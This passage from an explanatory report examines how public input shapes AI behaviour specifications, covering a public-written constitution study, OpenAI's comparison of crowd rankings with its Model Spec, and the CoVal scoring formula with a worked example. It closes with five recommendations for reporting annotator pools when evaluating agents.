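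This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also throws out whatever the groups disagree about, so the resulting list is least helpful for contested acts. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be honest and still disagree about the van. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest asking people about particular cases too.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and maths. Although a representative sample wrote the public's version, both models' answers to political survey questions were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives.

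The researchers also had a good deal of influence. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, and cut more than 1,100 statements to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. They chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and avoid speaking for any group, so we can't tell whether, say, religious conservatives were as happy with the result as everyone else.

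OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's existing code for model behavior, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked four possible replies to each value-laden prompt. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

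The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules. Participants had to read English. OpenAI reports agreement by section of the Spec, not by participants' background, so the figure can't show whether Kenyans or Indians agreed less than Americans. OpenAI treated the public's answers as evidence, in Coyne's terms, and kept the authority itself, adopting some of the changes the answers suggested, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

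In the same study, participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned roughly 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, into a way of scoring models. Each criterion that a reply meets contributes

$$\text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of raters}}$$

and the program divides the total by the highest total possible. Take a question about universal basic income, with invented ratings. Sixteen people give "covers both sides" an average of 6, which is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points. The same number give "implies that poor people are lazy" an average of −5, worth −10. One person adds "explains where the idea came from" and rates it 4, for 4 points. The best possible total is 16. A reply that only covers both sides scores 12/16, or 0.75, and one that also insults the poor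 scores 2/16, or about 0.13.

Taking the fourth root of the number of raters gives widely rated criteria only a little more weight. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so a criterion its author rates 10 adds 10 points, while one that 16 people rate 4 on average adds 8.

A condensed version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt and counts how many a reply meets. Hitzig and colleagues say this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

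To validate the scores, they had 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This held for returning and new participants and for both versions of the criteria. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, because combining rankings averages out much of the disagreement between individuals.

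The full and condensed versions put replies in the same order about 90% of the time. But an overall success rate would hardly change if the condensed version served a small group badly, so breaking the 60% down by country or religion would be a better test. All three projects dealt with how chatbots should answer, so a project on agents could borrow their methods but not their results.

### What to report

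A project can defend almost any of these choices if readers can see which one it made. Five pieces of information are enough for most purposes:

1. The pool: how many people took part, where and how the project recruited them, which traits it recorded, how many items each person labelled, and whom it removed and why. If annotators applied a rule, the report should also name the rule's authors.
2. The instruction, word for word, and whether it asked for annotators' own views.
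3. The combining rule, including what happened to ties and disputes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* sets a good example here, since its researchers kept the original labels and gave a written reason for each one they settled afterwards.
4. Results for each group large enough to report, with margins of error that allow for repeated labels from the same person.
5. Whether the ranking of the agents survives a change of pool and, if not, which pools reverse it.

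None of this needs much space. For an invented comparison of two negotiating agents, the whole statement could be:

> We recruited 300 adults in Kenya and 300 in Germany through an online panel. Each judged 20 of 400 acts, and we removed nobody. We asked, "Do you personally think the agent did something wrong?" and recorded the share who said yes. Kenyans flagged 31% of agent A's acts and 24% of agent B's. Germans flagged 22% of agent A's and 18% of agent B's. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Agent A had the higher rate in at least 95% of redrawn pools, whatever the mix of the two countries. We did not ask about religion or politics, so we can't say whether the ranking would hold across those groups.
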